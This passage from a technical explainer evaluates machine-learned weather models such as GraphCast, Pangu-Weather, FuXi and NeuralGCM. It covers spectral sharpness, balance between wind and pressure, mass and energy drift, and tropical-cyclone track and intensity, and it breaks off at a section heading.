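By day ten, FuXi has less than half of ERA5's energy at wavelengths just below 3,128 km, but too much at the finest scales. Kasteleyn and colleagues suspect that artificial noise between neighbouring grid cells causes the excess. Effective resolution measures only shortfalls, so it can't detect this. They therefore add a spectral residual, the RMSE between the logarithms of the forecast and ERA5 spectra, which counts both surpluses and deficits at every scale. They also measure how much the two spectra differ in the share of energy at each scale. FuXi has the worst ten-day result on both measures.

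Small-scale wind energy in the atmosphere comes from fronts, thunderstorms and flow over mountains, all of which depend on the larger weather pattern. Random differences between grid cells, unrelated to that pattern, increase a forecast's squared error and create false areas of converging wind, which imply rising air.

GenCast, Google DeepMind's learned ensemble model, has a similar fault. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* reports that GenCast's kinetic energy at wavelengths below 400 km rises as the forecast proceeds, until the spectrum flattens into a plateau typical of white noise. Numerical models instead lose energy at these scales.

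### A loss function that doesn't reward weaker waves

Subich and colleagues used the spectrum to change what a network learns. At each total wavenumber *k*, let *A* be the amplitude of the forecast (the square root of its energy there) and *B* the amplitude of the reference. Let *c* be their coherence, the correlation between the two sets of coefficients. Coherence is 1 if all the waves line up and 0 if their positions are unrelated. The mean squared error is then a sum over wavenumbers:

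$$\mathrm{MSE}=\sum_k\Big[(A_k-B_k)^2+2A_kB_k(1-c_k)\Big]$$

The squared difference is the error in amplitude. The remaining term is the penalty for waves with the wrong phase, which means in the wrong place. Because that penalty is multiplied by *A*, a network can reduce it by weakening the waves instead of placing them better. Subich and colleagues removed this option by replacing the product *AB* with the larger of the two energies:

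$$\mathrm{AMSE}=\sum_k\Big[(A_k-B_k)^2+2\max(A_k^2,B_k^2)(1-c_k)\Big]$$

Suppose the reference amplitude is 1 and the coherence is 0.5. Under the ordinary loss, a full-strength forecast scores 1 and a half-strength forecast scores 0.75, so weakening the forecast lowers the loss. Under the adjusted loss, the same forecasts score 1 and 1.25. Full strength gives the lowest adjusted loss whatever the coherence, and the network can then improve only by positioning the waves more accurately.

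They used this loss to continue training a released version of GraphCast. This took about 26 days of computing on a single graphics processor, compared with about a year to train a similar model from scratch. They began with single six-hour steps and extended the rollout to three days, then tested the resulting model on forecasts from 2022.

In five-day forecasts, the original GraphCast had lost 25% of its energy at wavenumber 32, a wavelength of 1,250 km. This value combines all the predicted variables, so it isn't comparable with the wind results above. The retrained model was slightly too smooth at intermediate scales but recovered at finer ones, and in longer forecasts it had too much energy beyond about wavenumber 250. Subich and colleagues took that point, a wavelength of 160 km, as its effective resolution. The retrained model is sharper, but the reported improvement from 1,250 to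 160 km compares the onset of smoothing in one model with the onset of noise in the other, so the ratio of the two numbers has no exact meaning.

Training on longer rollouts helped this model, although it usually blurs forecasts. When trained only on single steps, the model had excess energy at scales of about 450 km and smaller and was less accurate. Extending the rollout to three days reduced both problems.

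The retrained model also had more realistic surface winds. At North American weather stations, the original GraphCast's five-day winds were too weak across the whole distribution, while the new version matched the HRES analysis. The new version also no longer made tropical cyclones weaker than they are in that analysis, and its errors in cyclone position were unchanged. The sharpness of near-ground temperature hardly changed, because much of the fine detail follows from terrain height, which the network receives as an input.

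### Whether the added detail improved the forecast

A network could satisfy a spectral requirement by adding the same static noise to every map. To check for this, Subich and colleagues built ensembles from nine forecasts started 12 hours apart and valid at the same time. Noise that didn't depend on the weather would not make the members' spread more realistic. They also continued GraphCast's training with two ordinary loss functions, to separate the effect of the new loss from the effect of extra training. The table gives the CRPS at five days, where lower is better.

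| Version of GraphCast | Z500 (m²/s²) | Temperature, 850 hPa (K) | Humidity, 700 hPa (g/kg) | Eastward wind, 850 hPa (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.3 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 1.340 |
| Retrained on squared error | 82.1 | 0.664 | 0.526 | 1.335 |
| Retrained on absolute error | 80.6 | 0.654 | 0.499 | 1.313 |
| Retrained on the adjusted loss | 80.5 | 0.653 | 0.510 | 1.341 |

The adjusted loss lowered the CRPS for Z500 by about 5%, but extra training on squared error alone provided more than half of that gain. The version trained on absolute error did equally well for Z500 and temperature and better for humidity and wind, although its fine scales were still too smooth. At 7.5 days, the adjusted loss was about 1% better for Z500 and temperature. It made short-range rainfall forecasts worse. Rain falls in small areas and is never negative, so a sum of waves describes it poorly.

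The CRPS results therefore show that GraphCast could regain most of its missing detail with little or no worsening of this score, except for rainfall, but not that sharpness itself made the forecasts much better. The benefit is clearest in strong winds, which barely affect a global average.

### A correct spectrum in a wrong field

A spectrum can be used to detect a forecast that is too smooth or too noisy, but not to confirm that the detail forms real weather. If someone took ERA5's wind for one day, kept the strength of every wave, and gave each wave a random phase, the new field would have the same spectrum at every wavenumber. Its fronts and cyclones would be gone, because these exist only where many waves line up.

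The adjusted loss reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. It rewards correct phases wherever the network can predict them. At scales where prediction is impossible, coherence stays near zero whatever the network does, so the loss depends only on having the right amount of energy, which noise could supply as well as a plausible storm. Subich and colleagues therefore call correct amplitudes a necessary condition for physical plausibility and say their method doesn't guarantee that plausibility. Their 3.5-day forecast of the 2022 winter storm Eunice is encouraging. At scales below about 800 km, the original and retrained models showed very similar structures, which were stronger in the retrained model, so in this case the training had mostly amplified existing weather features.

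### ERA5 is smoother than the atmosphere

ERA5 is also an imperfect reference, because its coarser grid gives it less energy at small scales than the HRES analysis. When Kasteleyn and colleagues used that analysis as the reference instead, the spectral residual of HRES at 12 hours fell from 0.71 to 0.05, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 1.45 to 2.13. Part of the apparent error in HRES was detail that ERA5 lacks. The effective resolutions hardly changed, because most models cross the 50% line at scales where the two references are similar. GraphCast's ten-day value, for example, went from 1,127 to 1,098 km.

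A learned model that matches ERA5's spectrum has therefore reproduced the smoothness of its training data. Some learned models may be even smoother than the data they were trained on. Göcke and colleagues found that the German learned model seemed to amplify a loss of energy already present in the reanalysis they trained it on.

The HRES analysis also differs from the real atmosphere. At North American stations in early 2022, the strongest 2% of observed winds were above about 11.5 m/s, compared with about 10 m/s in the analysis. Some difference is normal, since a grid value represents a whole area and a station measures one point. There is no agreed reference for the mesoscale as a whole. In 2021, Wang and Sardeshmukh compared spectra from several reanalyses and models and found that they disagreed. They concluded that the true mesoscale spectrum "remains basically unknown", according to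 NOAA's *New research challenges long-held belief about kinetic energy spectrum in the troposphere*. In the American numerical model they examined, mesoscale energy depended strongly on how the model represented tropical thunderstorms and damping.

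## Whether predicted wind, pressure and mass fit together

A kinetic energy spectrum describes only the wind, so it can't show whether the wind fits the pressure pattern. Outside the tropics, air more than a kilometre or so above the ground flows nearly parallel to the lines of equal pressure, and faster where the lines are closer together. The small part of the wind that departs from this pattern makes air rise over large areas, and much of the rain outside the tropics depends on this rising air. Learned weather models reproduce the main pattern well at large scales but are less reliable on the departures from it.

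### Geostrophic, hydrostatic and thermal-wind balance

Two forces dominate large-scale horizontal motion. The pressure-gradient force pushes air from high pressure towards low, and the Coriolis force, an effect of the Earth's rotation, turns moving air to the right in the Northern Hemisphere. The geostrophic wind is the wind at which these forces cancel exactly. On a surface of constant pressure, its eastward and northward components are

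$$u_g=-\frac{1}{f}\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial y},\qquad v_g=\frac{1}{f}\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x},\qquad f=2\Omega\sin\varphi$$

Here Φ is the geopotential, the height of the pressure surface multiplied by gravity (9.81 m/s²). *x* points east and *y* north, Ω is the Earth's rotation rate (7.29 × 10⁻⁵ per second), and *φ* is the latitude.

If the 500 hPa surface drops by 200 metres over 1,000 km towards the north, the geopotential falls by 0.00196 m²/s² per metre. Dividing this by the Coriolis parameter *f*, which is 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ per second at 45°N, gives a geostrophic wind of 19 m/s from the west. A forecast with this pressure pattern and a steady wind of 10 m/s would be inconsistent.

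Temperature enters through hydrostatic balance, in which the upward pressure force on a layer of air supports its weight. A warm layer is thicker than a cold one between the same two pressures:

$$\Phi_{500}-\Phi_{850}=R_d\,\overline{T}_v\,\ln\frac{850}{500}$$

*R<sub>d</sub>* is the gas constant of dry air (287 J/kg/K), and *T<sub>v</sub>* is the layer's mean temperature with a small correction for humidity. Each extra degree makes this layer about 15.5 metres thicker.

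Together, the two balances determine how the wind changes with height, a relation called thermal-wind balance. If the layer is 10 degrees colder 1,000 km to the north, it is 155 metres thinner there, so the 500 hPa surface slopes down to the north more steeply than the 850 hPa surface. The geostrophic wind from the west must therefore be about 15 m/s stronger at 500 hPa than at 850 hPa.

### Why rain depends on the small departures

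The ageostrophic wind is the actual wind minus the geostrophic wind. If the actual wind in the example blows at 21 m/s from the west and 3 m/s from the south, the ageostrophic wind has components of 2 and 3 m/s. Its speed is 3.6 m/s, or 19% of the geostrophic speed.

Its importance comes from its divergence. For any horizontal wind, the divergence *δ* and vorticity *ζ* are

$$\delta=\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}+\frac{\partial v}{\partial y},\qquad \zeta=\frac{\partial v}{\partial x}-\frac{\partial u}{\partial y}$$

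Vorticity measures how fast the air spins. Divergence is positive where air spreads out and negative where it converges. The geostrophic wind can have strong vorticity, but its divergence is small and comes only from the change in the Coriolis parameter *f* with latitude. Nearly all convergence therefore comes from the ageostrophic wind.

Air that converges near the ground has to go up. The continuity equation, which expresses the conservation of mass, makes this exact:

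$$\frac{\partial \omega}{\partial p}=-\delta$$

Here *ω* is the rate at which the pressure of a moving parcel of air changes, and it is negative when the air rises. Suppose the wind converges at 10⁻⁵ per second throughout the layer between 1000 and 500 hPa, a change of only 1 m/s over 100 km. The air at 500 hPa then rises at about 7 cm/s, or 6 km a day. The rising air expands and cools, and its water vapour condenses into cloud and rain. A wind error of 1 m/s hardly affects a global RMSE, but in this example it could remove all the ascent.

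### Pangu-Weather's missing vertical motion

Bonavita compared the average geostrophic and ageostrophic wind speeds at each height, at latitudes above 20°, in Pangu-Weather, ERA5 and the IFS. Both winds were weaker in Pangu-Weather than in ERA5, and they weakened further between 12 hours and five days ahead. The ageostrophic wind weakened proportionally more, so its ratio to the geostrophic wind fell. In the IFS, both speeds and their ratio stayed close to ERA5's.

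A lower ratio means that the forecast wind is closer to geostrophic balance than the real wind is. Bonavita still treats this as a growing inconsistency between wind and pressure, because real weather systems depart more strongly from that balance. Pangu-Weather's maps had plausible highs and lows but too little of the ageostrophic motion that should accompany them.

The divergence had the same fault. Its average size relative to the vorticity fell steadily during Pangu-Weather's forecasts but stayed nearly constant in forecasts from the IFS and from the older IFS version that produced ERA5.

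Pangu-Weather doesn't forecast vertical motion, so Bonavita derived it from the horizontal winds with the continuity equation. A test on a numerical forecast, which also computes vertical motion directly, showed that this method works fairly well over oceans and low ground but fails over mountains, where some pressure surfaces lie below the ground. Over the sea, vertical motion at 500 hPa was about 40% weaker in Pangu-Weather than in the ERA5-based forecasts, which have the same nominal resolution. It was about half as strong as in the IFS, partly because the IFS has a finer grid.

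The averages cover only a few days, 7 to 9 September 2023 for wind speed and 7 to 10 September for vertical motion, so 40% may not be typical of other seasons. The direction of the error is better supported, because Pangu-Weather also lost more of its divergent wind than of its rotational wind at the same wavelength in the July 2021 forecast that Li and colleagues examined. The damping rule would produce this difference because divergent wind is harder to predict, whereas a filter that weakened all motion of a given size equally would not.

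### Balance residuals over a full year

PhysMetrics.Weather provides a much larger sample, with ten-day forecasts from every day of 2020. Kasteleyn and colleagues calculate the geostrophic wind from each forecast's own geopotential and take the root mean square of its vector difference from the forecast wind. They then subtract the same quantity for ERA5. This excess is zero when the forecast departs from balance as much as ERA5 does, and negative when it departs less. They treat hydrostatic balance in the same way, comparing the thickness of the layer between 850 and 500 hPa with the thickness implied by the forecast temperatures.

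| Model | Geostrophic excess, 12 hours (m/s) | 120 hours | 240 hours | Hydrostatic excess, 240 hours (m²/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.17 | −1.7 |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.95 | 1.74 | 1.76 | −12.3 |
| GraphCast | −0.25 | 0.40 | 2.08 | −19.5 |
| NeuralGCM | −0.32 | −0.52 | −0.50 | −11.9 |
| FuXi | 4.90 | 16.65 | 28.79 | −33.6 |

GraphCast's geostrophic excess is close to zero for the first five days, and Pangu-Weather's stays below 2 m/s. By day ten, FuXi's wind is so far out of balance with its pressure that the excess is larger than the 19 m/s wind in the example above.

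As with effective resolution, RMSE contains little information about whether predicted wind and pressure fit together. Differences in the geostrophic residual accounted for at most 5% of the variation in Pangu-Weather's daily RMSE.

### Why the two kinds of test can disagree

Bonavita reports that Pangu-Weather has too little ageostrophic wind, whereas Kasteleyn and colleagues report that its wind departs too much from geostrophic balance. The findings on GraphCast also seem hard to reconcile. Its wind departs only slightly too much from geostrophic balance on day five, but Kochkov and colleagues found that its geostrophic and ageostrophic winds matched ERA5 less and less well as the forecast went on.

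These results are compatible because the studies measure different things. Bonavita and Kochkov and colleagues compare average wind speeds and their ratio at each height. The PhysMetrics.Weather residual combines every mismatch between wind and pressure into one total, whether it is a real ageostrophic wind or an error. For example, ERA5 might have an ageostrophic wind of 6 m/s in a storm and none in a calm area of the same size, while a forecast has 3 m/s in the storm and a spurious 5.2 m/s in the calm area. The root mean square is 4.2 m/s in both cases, so the forecast's excess over ERA5 is zero, although it has lost half of the ageostrophic wind that produces the storm's rain.

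Small errors in the height field can easily create such mismatches, because the geostrophic wind depends on height differences between nearby points. On a 0.25-degree grid, an error of one metre in the height difference between points 56 km apart changes the geostrophic wind by 1.7 m/s at 45° latitude. At 10°, where *f* is a quarter as large, the change is 6.9 m/s. Kasteleyn and colleagues included latitudes down to 10° and kept each model's own grid, so their residual is sensitive to these small errors. Kochkov and colleagues used latitudes from 30° to 70° and first averaged the forecasts onto a 1.5-degree grid, which removes much of the noise.

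The Norwegian weather service's regional model Bris made both errors in its forecasts of Poly, a storm that crossed the Netherlands on 5 July 2023. Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026) examined these forecasts in *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model*. On the original 2.5 km grid, Bris had much stronger ageostrophic winds than the numerical model and the analysis, and the excess grew with lead time. Averaging the fields over blocks of 13 by 13 grid points brought these winds close to those in the numerical model, so fine-scale noise had caused most of the imbalance.

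Near the storm's centre the error had the opposite sign, with Bris's winds too close to balance. Pasquini and colleagues fitted a smooth surface to the geopotential to remove the noise that had hidden this, and compared the winds with gradient-wind balance, which adds the centrifugal force of the curved flow. Bris's winds were mostly within 5 m/s of this balance, while departures in the numerical model and the analysis were up to three times as large.

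A model can match the observed ageostrophic share of the wind and still have winds that are too weak, because the actual and geostrophic winds can weaken together. In *Run it Back* (2026), a learned model that generates weather sequences leading to a fixed final state kept the ageostrophic share of the midlatitude wind within 0.005 of ERA5's, averaged over each of three sequences. At the end farthest from the fixed state, its winds were 1.1 to 1.8 m/s too weak, but the height gradients had weakened with them, which preserved the balance. A second model's winds were 1.6 to 2.2 m/s too weak, but its geostrophic winds had weakened by only 0.5 to 0.8 m/s, so its ageostrophic share was too high and only this model fails a test of balance.

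### Good balance scores from smooth fields

All five models in the table have a smaller hydrostatic residual than ERA5. GraphCast's value of −19.5 m²/s² corresponds to about 0.13 degrees in the mean temperature of the layer. This doesn't mean that GraphCast obeys hydrostatic balance better than the atmosphere does, because ERA5's residual comes mainly from data assimilation and from interpolation between levels. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) puts ERA5's departure from balance at around 0.1 degrees at 500 hPa. Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute the learned models' falling residuals to smoothing, which removes the sharp local variations that produce imbalance.

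NeuralGCM and Pangu-Weather have almost the same hydrostatic value on day ten, −11.9 and −12.3, but probably for different reasons, which the residual alone can't distinguish. NeuralGCM's solver assumes hydrostatic balance in its equations, while Pangu-Weather has no such equation and produces smoother fields than ERA5.

The problem is clearer in a combined score from Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*. They tested ten learned models on 30 starting dates and scored each one from 0 to 1 on geostrophic balance, thermal-wind balance, hydrostatic balance and low divergence relative to vorticity. The physical consistency score is the average of the four parts:

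$$\mathrm{PCS}=\frac14\sum_{i=1}^{4}\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{R_i}{R_{i,\max}}\right)$$

*R<sub>i</sub>* measures the departure from each balance, and *R<sub>i,max</sub>* is the value taken to indicate severe imbalance. ERA5 itself scores only about 0.55, because real weather is never fully balanced. Pangu-Weather scores about 0.63 throughout its forecasts. Its low divergence, which Bonavita counts as a fault, raises this score.

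Garg and colleagues recognise that a balance score well above ERA5's indicates motion that is too constrained, but they include the score in an overall ranking in which higher is always better. Across the models, the score had a correlation of −0.86 with a measure of how realistic the spectrum was, so models with more realistic detail tended to have lower balance scores. Of ECMWF's two learned models, the smoother AIFS Single scored 0.63 on day five and the ensemble version scored 0.47, equally far above and below ERA5. Garg and colleagues suggest that the random noise used to create the ensemble adds unrealistic divergence.

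The distance from ERA5's score is therefore more informative than the score itself, but it can also mislead. On day five, FuXi and FourCastNet 3 both scored 0.54. FourCastNet 3 still scored 0.54 on day 15, while FuXi's score fell from 0.61 on day one to 0.34 on day 15. In PhysMetrics.Weather, FuXi already had by far the largest geostrophic error on day five, but the score averages four balances, so it can look normal even when one of them is badly wrong.

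### Drift in air, water and energy

Mass and energy budgets also test a forecast. The total mass of dry air in the atmosphere hardly changes in ten days, so a trend in the forecast total means the model is creating or destroying air. Water and energy do change, through evaporation, rain and radiation, so Kasteleyn and colleagues compare the forecast trends in both with those in ERA5. The table gives the drift over ten-day forecasts, in per cent per day.

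| Model | Dry air | Water vapour, relative to ERA5 | Total energy, relative to ERA5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | +0.0003 | −0.101 | −0.0101 |
| Pangu-Weather | +0.0023 | −0.270 | −0.0175 |
| GraphCast | −0.0031 | +0.185 | −0.0023 |
| NeuralGCM | −0.0001 | +0.018 | +0.0029 |

Over ten days, Pangu-Weather loses about 2.7% of the atmosphere's water vapour compared with ERA5, and GraphCast gains about 1.8%. The errors in dry air are much smaller. GraphCast loses dry air equivalent to about 0.3 hPa of average surface pressure, which would matter little in a ten-day forecast but could accumulate in a simulation of several years.

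NeuralGCM's dry-air result is weaker evidence than it appears. The archived forecasts don't include its surface pressure, so Kasteleyn and colleagues substituted ERA5's, which supplies most of the quantity they were testing. They acknowledge that this is not a strict test of the model's own budget. Making the same substitution for HRES barely changed its long-term drift, but HRES had almost no drift to begin with, so this doesn't show whether the substitution could hide a larger drift.

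A small drift in total energy can also hide larger errors. Water vapour holds roughly 2.5% of the energy in this budget, so GraphCast's extra water should add about 0.005% a day to the total. But the total fell by 0.002% a day, so losses in other forms of energy more than offset the gain.

Numerical models also drift, so conservation doesn't cleanly separate them from learned models. HRES loses about 1% of its water vapour in ten days compared with ERA5, and its energy drift is more than four times GraphCast's. Kasteleyn and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because ECMWF tunes HRES for accuracy in the first days rather than for closed budgets over long periods. HRES still does better than both purely learned models on dry air and water.

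ERA5 doesn't close its budgets either. Data assimilation can add or remove mass, water and energy each time it adjusts the modelled atmosphere to fit new observations. A model trained on ERA5 is trained to predict these adjustments along with the weather. Comparing a model's trend with ERA5's therefore tests how well the model reproduces its training data, and only indirectly tests conservation.

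The choice of reference can change a ranking. Kasteleyn and colleagues also compared the distribution of lapse rates, the rate at which temperature falls with height. Pangu-Weather and NeuralGCM appeared more realistic than HRES when compared with ERA5, but HRES did better than the learned models when compared with the HRES analysis. The ten-day drift figures hardly changed, so the choice of reference matters much more for the lapse-rate ranking than for the budgets.

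### Hybrid models and added constraints

Learned models acquire much of the large-scale balance between wind and pressure without any explicit constraint. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) converted the internal states of GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather into weather maps after every stage of calculation. Motions the size of ordinary highs and lows were in geostrophic balance at every stage, while smaller ones came into balance only in the later stages.

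A hybrid model such as NeuralGCM gets more of the balance between wind and pressure from its solver's equations. In Kochkov and colleagues' comparison, its geostrophic wind, ageostrophic wind and their ratio were all closer to ERA5 than GraphCast's at most heights and lead times. Its geostrophic profile worsened slightly in the first few days and hardly changed after day five. HRES was slightly closer to ERA5 than NeuralGCM was.

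NeuralGCM's solver doesn't guarantee that every variable is realistic. The model's ensemble version occasionally forecasts small negative amounts of cloud water, which is physically impossible. NeuralGCM also costs about six times as much to train as GraphCast or Pangu-Weather, according to Kasteleyn and colleagues.

Other developers keep a purely learned model and add constraints to it. Kasteleyn and colleagues describe loss terms that penalise drift in global totals or inconsistency between variables, as well as networks with hydrostatic balance built in. A built-in equation can rule out a particular violation that a penalty would only discourage. Neither necessarily repairs other relations, so a model with exact hydrostatic balance could still have too little convergence. Developers have usually tested such models with measures designed for the constraint they added, so it is hard to tell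 how much the rest of the forecast has improved.

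## Tropical cyclones: accurate tracks, weak winds

Bonavita compared two forecasts of Typhoon Doksuri in late July 2023, both made five and a half days ahead. The central pressure was 957 hPa in the IFS forecast and 986 hPa in Pangu-Weather's, which reduced the typhoon to a shallow low. The best track, the agreed record of a cyclone's position and intensity compiled afterwards, gives 944 hPa. Assuming a typical surrounding pressure of about 1010 hPa, the IFS storm was 80% as deep as the real one and Pangu-Weather's was 36% as deep.

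Larger samples of storms show the same pattern. Early learned models predicted cyclone tracks about as well as the best numerical models, but almost always predicted winds that were too weak.

### Why track and intensity are different problems

A tropical cyclone is carried along mainly by the winds of much larger weather patterns. Learned models predict these patterns well, which improves their average scores. A model can therefore get the track right even if its cyclone is too weak.

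Intensity usually means the strongest sustained wind 10 metres above the surface. This wind blows in a ring around the eye, often about 40 km from the centre, or less than two cells on a 0.25-degree grid. Changes in intensity depend strongly on small-scale processes, such as thunderstorms and the transfer of energy from sea to air (DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts*).

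A cyclone gets its energy from warm water. Vapour from the sea condenses in thunderstorms near the centre and releases heat, which lowers the pressure and draws in more air. The storm can weaken if winds that change with height let dry air into it, or if it stirs up cold water from below. *TCBench*, a benchmark for cyclone forecasts (Gomez et al., 2026), notes that most learned models predict only atmospheric variables. They therefore don't forecast the sea temperature under the storm, which probably makes intensity even harder to predict.

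### Results for the storms of 2018 and 2023

Ben Bouallègue and colleagues also compared Pangu-Weather with the IFS on the cyclones of 2018. Pangu-Weather's position errors were larger on the first day and slightly smaller after the second day, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Part of the later advantage came from a known fault in the IFS, which moved cyclones too slowly. Pangu-Weather's errors in central pressure were clearly larger because its storms were too shallow.

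Pangu-Weather also lost more of the weaker storms than the IFS did. Of the 107 cyclones in the sample, 51 reached hurricane strength, a sustained wind of at least 64 knots (33 m/s). The five-day IFS forecasts contained 34 of these, and the Pangu-Weather forecasts contained 33. The IFS forecasts contained 52 of the 56 weaker storms, and the Pangu-Weather forecasts contained 28.

DeMaria and colleagues' test was closer to how forecasters would use the models. They scored more than 1,200 forecasts of Northern Hemisphere cyclones from May to November 2023, using the procedures of the US National Hurricane Center. The forecasts came from Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and two versions of FourCastNet, all started from the American weather service's analysis. Except for the older FourCastNet, the learned models had track errors similar to those of ECMWF's model. GraphCast had the smallest track errors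 from day four onwards, by up to 13%, but this lead wasn't statistically significant.

The intensity errors rose quickly and levelled off at about 40 knots after three days. The average bias was almost as large as the average absolute error, so nearly every forecast was too low. However, the older FourCastNet produced winds above 500 knots in three forecasts, which DeMaria and colleagues left out of the statistics because any forecaster would have rejected them immediately.

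Forecasters rarely use raw model output for cyclones. A new run arrives too late for their deadline, so they take the previous one, usually six hours old, and shift it to match the storm's current position and intensity. If the old run predicted 50-knot winds for the present hour and the storm has 80-knot winds, they add 30 knots to the rest of the forecast. This adjustment removed part of the bias toward weak winds. The adjusted wind forecasts were still worse than a simple statistical baseline that uses only the storm's recent behaviour and how past storms usually behaved, so they had no skill by the Hurricane Center's standard.

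The learned models' track forecasts were useful straight away. The Hurricane Center averages several models into a consensus, and adding the four learned models reduced its five-day track error by 11%. Official five-day track forecasts for the Atlantic had been improving by about 2% a year, so the reduction equaled more than five years of progress. Adding all four models to the intensity consensus made its forecasts worse, significantly so between 12 and 60 hours ahead.

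### How much weakening position error would cause

To find out whether squared-error training could explain the weak winds, DeMaria and colleagues replaced the cyclone with an idealised vortex. Its wind speed at distance *r* from the centre is

$$V(r)=\begin{cases}V_m\,\dfrac{r}{r_m} & r\le r_m\\[2ex] V_m\left(\dfrac{r_m}{r}\right)^{1/2} & r>r_m\end{cases}$$

The wind in the vortex rises steadily from zero at the centre to its maximum *V<sub>m</sub>* at radius *r<sub>m</sub>*, then falls off slowly. The initial vortex sits on a 20 km grid, with an *r<sub>m</sub>* of 40 km and a *V<sub>m</sub>* of 53.3 knots, the average at the start of the learned forecasts.

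The learned models' track errors grew by about 15 km every six hours, so the vortex was moved by that distance. *V<sub>m</sub>* and *r<sub>m</sub>* were then chosen to minimise the squared difference between the displaced vortex and the original. Winds on opposite sides of the eye blow in opposite directions, so even a small shift causes large errors near the centre, which a weaker, broader vortex reduces. The calculation was repeated 28 times, once for each six-hour step of a seven-day forecast, starting each time from the previous step's weakened vortex.

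The vortex weakened throughout, and its radius of maximum wind roughly doubled in five days. By the end of the week, its maximum wind was close to the learned models' average. Forecasts of real hurricanes changed in a similar way. Hurricanes Dora and Lee kept a nearly constant intensity over the 24-hour periods examined, but in Pangu-Weather's forecasts their inner winds dropped quickly and the ring of strongest wind moved outwards.

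But the learned models weakened their storms much faster than this in the first 12 hours, so position error alone doesn't reproduce the whole decline. The calculation also assumes that a network damps the storm again at every step, as the best-fitting vortex does. The calculation shows that the double penalty is large enough to cause most of the eventual weakening, but it doesn't show that the penalty actually caused it.

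### Coarse grids, weak storms in ERA5, and averaging

Numerical models provide the best evidence on grid spacing because they involve no neural network. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues compared operational IFS forecasts with forecasts from the older IFS version used to produce ERA5, whose grid is about three times as coarse. The operational forecasts had smaller errors in central pressure. The researchers attribute this mainly to the finer grid and partly to other IFS improvements. A coarse grid therefore weakens cyclones even when a model solves the equations of motion.

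But the ERA5-based forecasts also had smaller pressure errors than Pangu-Weather, whose grid is about the same, so something besides grid spacing must have weakened Pangu-Weather's storms.

One possible cause of the weak winds is the ERA5 training data. Peak winds in ERA5's cyclones are too low, partly because of its coarse grid, so a network that imitated ERA5 perfectly would still forecast weak storms. DeMaria and colleagues argue that this can't be the only cause, because ECMWF's operational forecasts began about 20 knots too weak, while the learned models exceeded that bias within 12 hours and their storms kept weakening until about day three. But ERA5 has a coarser grid than the operational model, so its storms may be even weaker, which makes the argument less convincing. Some of the decline could come from the networks drifting from the stronger storms in the starting analysis towards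 the strength they had learned from ERA5.

The comparison with the ERA5-based forecasts is more informative. The numerical model behind them also produced the training data, with the same grid and the same weak storms, yet it predicted central pressure better than Pangu-Weather did. The training method is therefore the most likely cause of the difference.

Subich and colleagues provided a more direct test by retraining GraphCast. A change in training alone made its cyclones as strong as those in the HRES analysis, so averaging during training seems to explain most of the gap between the original GraphCast's cyclones and the analysis. It can't explain why cyclones in the analysis are weaker than the real storms, which is due to the grid and the limits of data assimilation. Models like GraphCast underestimate real storms by the sum of the two gaps.

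### Better locations in newer ensembles

Newer learned ensembles are rewarded in training for producing a realistic range of outcomes, which reduces the incentive to average. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared three of them with the IFS ensemble on 178 cyclones that reached hurricane strength. For the 125 storms from 2021 to 2023, they used FourCastNet 3 and a version of GenCast, both trained only on ERA5. For the 53 from 2025, they used an operational version of GenCast and FGN (distributed by Google as WeatherNext 2), both trained on ERA5 and then on HRES analyses.

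Each forecast had 49 or 50 members, ran for 15 days, and began about 12 hours before the first wind report for the storm. A tracking program searched every member for a pressure minimum with a warm core and matched the resulting track to the observed cyclone.

Many earlier studies scored only the average position of the members, which can be misleading. For Typhoon Bualoi in 2025, the IFS members split into several clusters, and the average doesn't show that there were several possible routes. Chalumeau and colleagues instead placed a small bell-shaped hill of probability at each member's storm position and added the hills to make a map *p<sub>t</sub>* for each lead time *t*. If *y<sub>t</sub>* is the observed position and *T* the number of lead times, the score is

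$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\ln p_t(y_t)$$

A lower score means the ensemble gave more probability to the storm's actual location. The table also shows how many members had a track that matched the storm.

| Seasons and model | Members with a matching track | Location score | Storms on which it beat the IFS ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–23: GenCast | 74.9% | 13.31 | 68% |
| 2021–23: FourCastNet 3 | 73.5% | 13.39 | 58% |
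| 2021–23: IFS ensemble | 72.4% | 13.49 | – |
| 2025: FGN | 78.9% | 12.13 | about 90% |
| 2025: GenCast, operational | 78.0% | 12.55 | 78% |
| 2025: IFS ensemble | 66.2% | 13.06 | – |

The score is logarithmic, so FGN's lead of 0.93 means it typically gave the observed position about 2.5 times the probability density that the IFS ensemble did. GenCast's lead of 0.18 in the earlier seasons corresponds to a factor of only 1.2.

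The location scores cover 106 of the 125 earlier storms and 41 of the 53 later ones. Chalumeau and colleagues kept a storm only if every model had at least ten matching members at five or more shared lead times. They also chose storms already known to have become hurricanes, so the scores don't penalize an ensemble for predicting cyclones that never form.

FGN also placed strong winds most accurately. For each storm and lead time, the comparison used the area with the strongest tenth of the winds, with a separate threshold for each model so that a uniformly weak forecast wasn't penalised. FGN's areas best matched those in the HRES analysis at nearly all lead times, followed by GenCast's and then the IFS ensemble's.

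*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by early September of the 2026 season, Google DeepMind's hurricane model had smaller track errors than all other publicly available guidance in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. It also outperformed the Hurricane Center's official forecasts. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October, the model correctly forecast from the start that Hurricane Isaias would head towards the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first predicted a landfall in southeastern Louisiana.

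### Peak winds in the same forecasts

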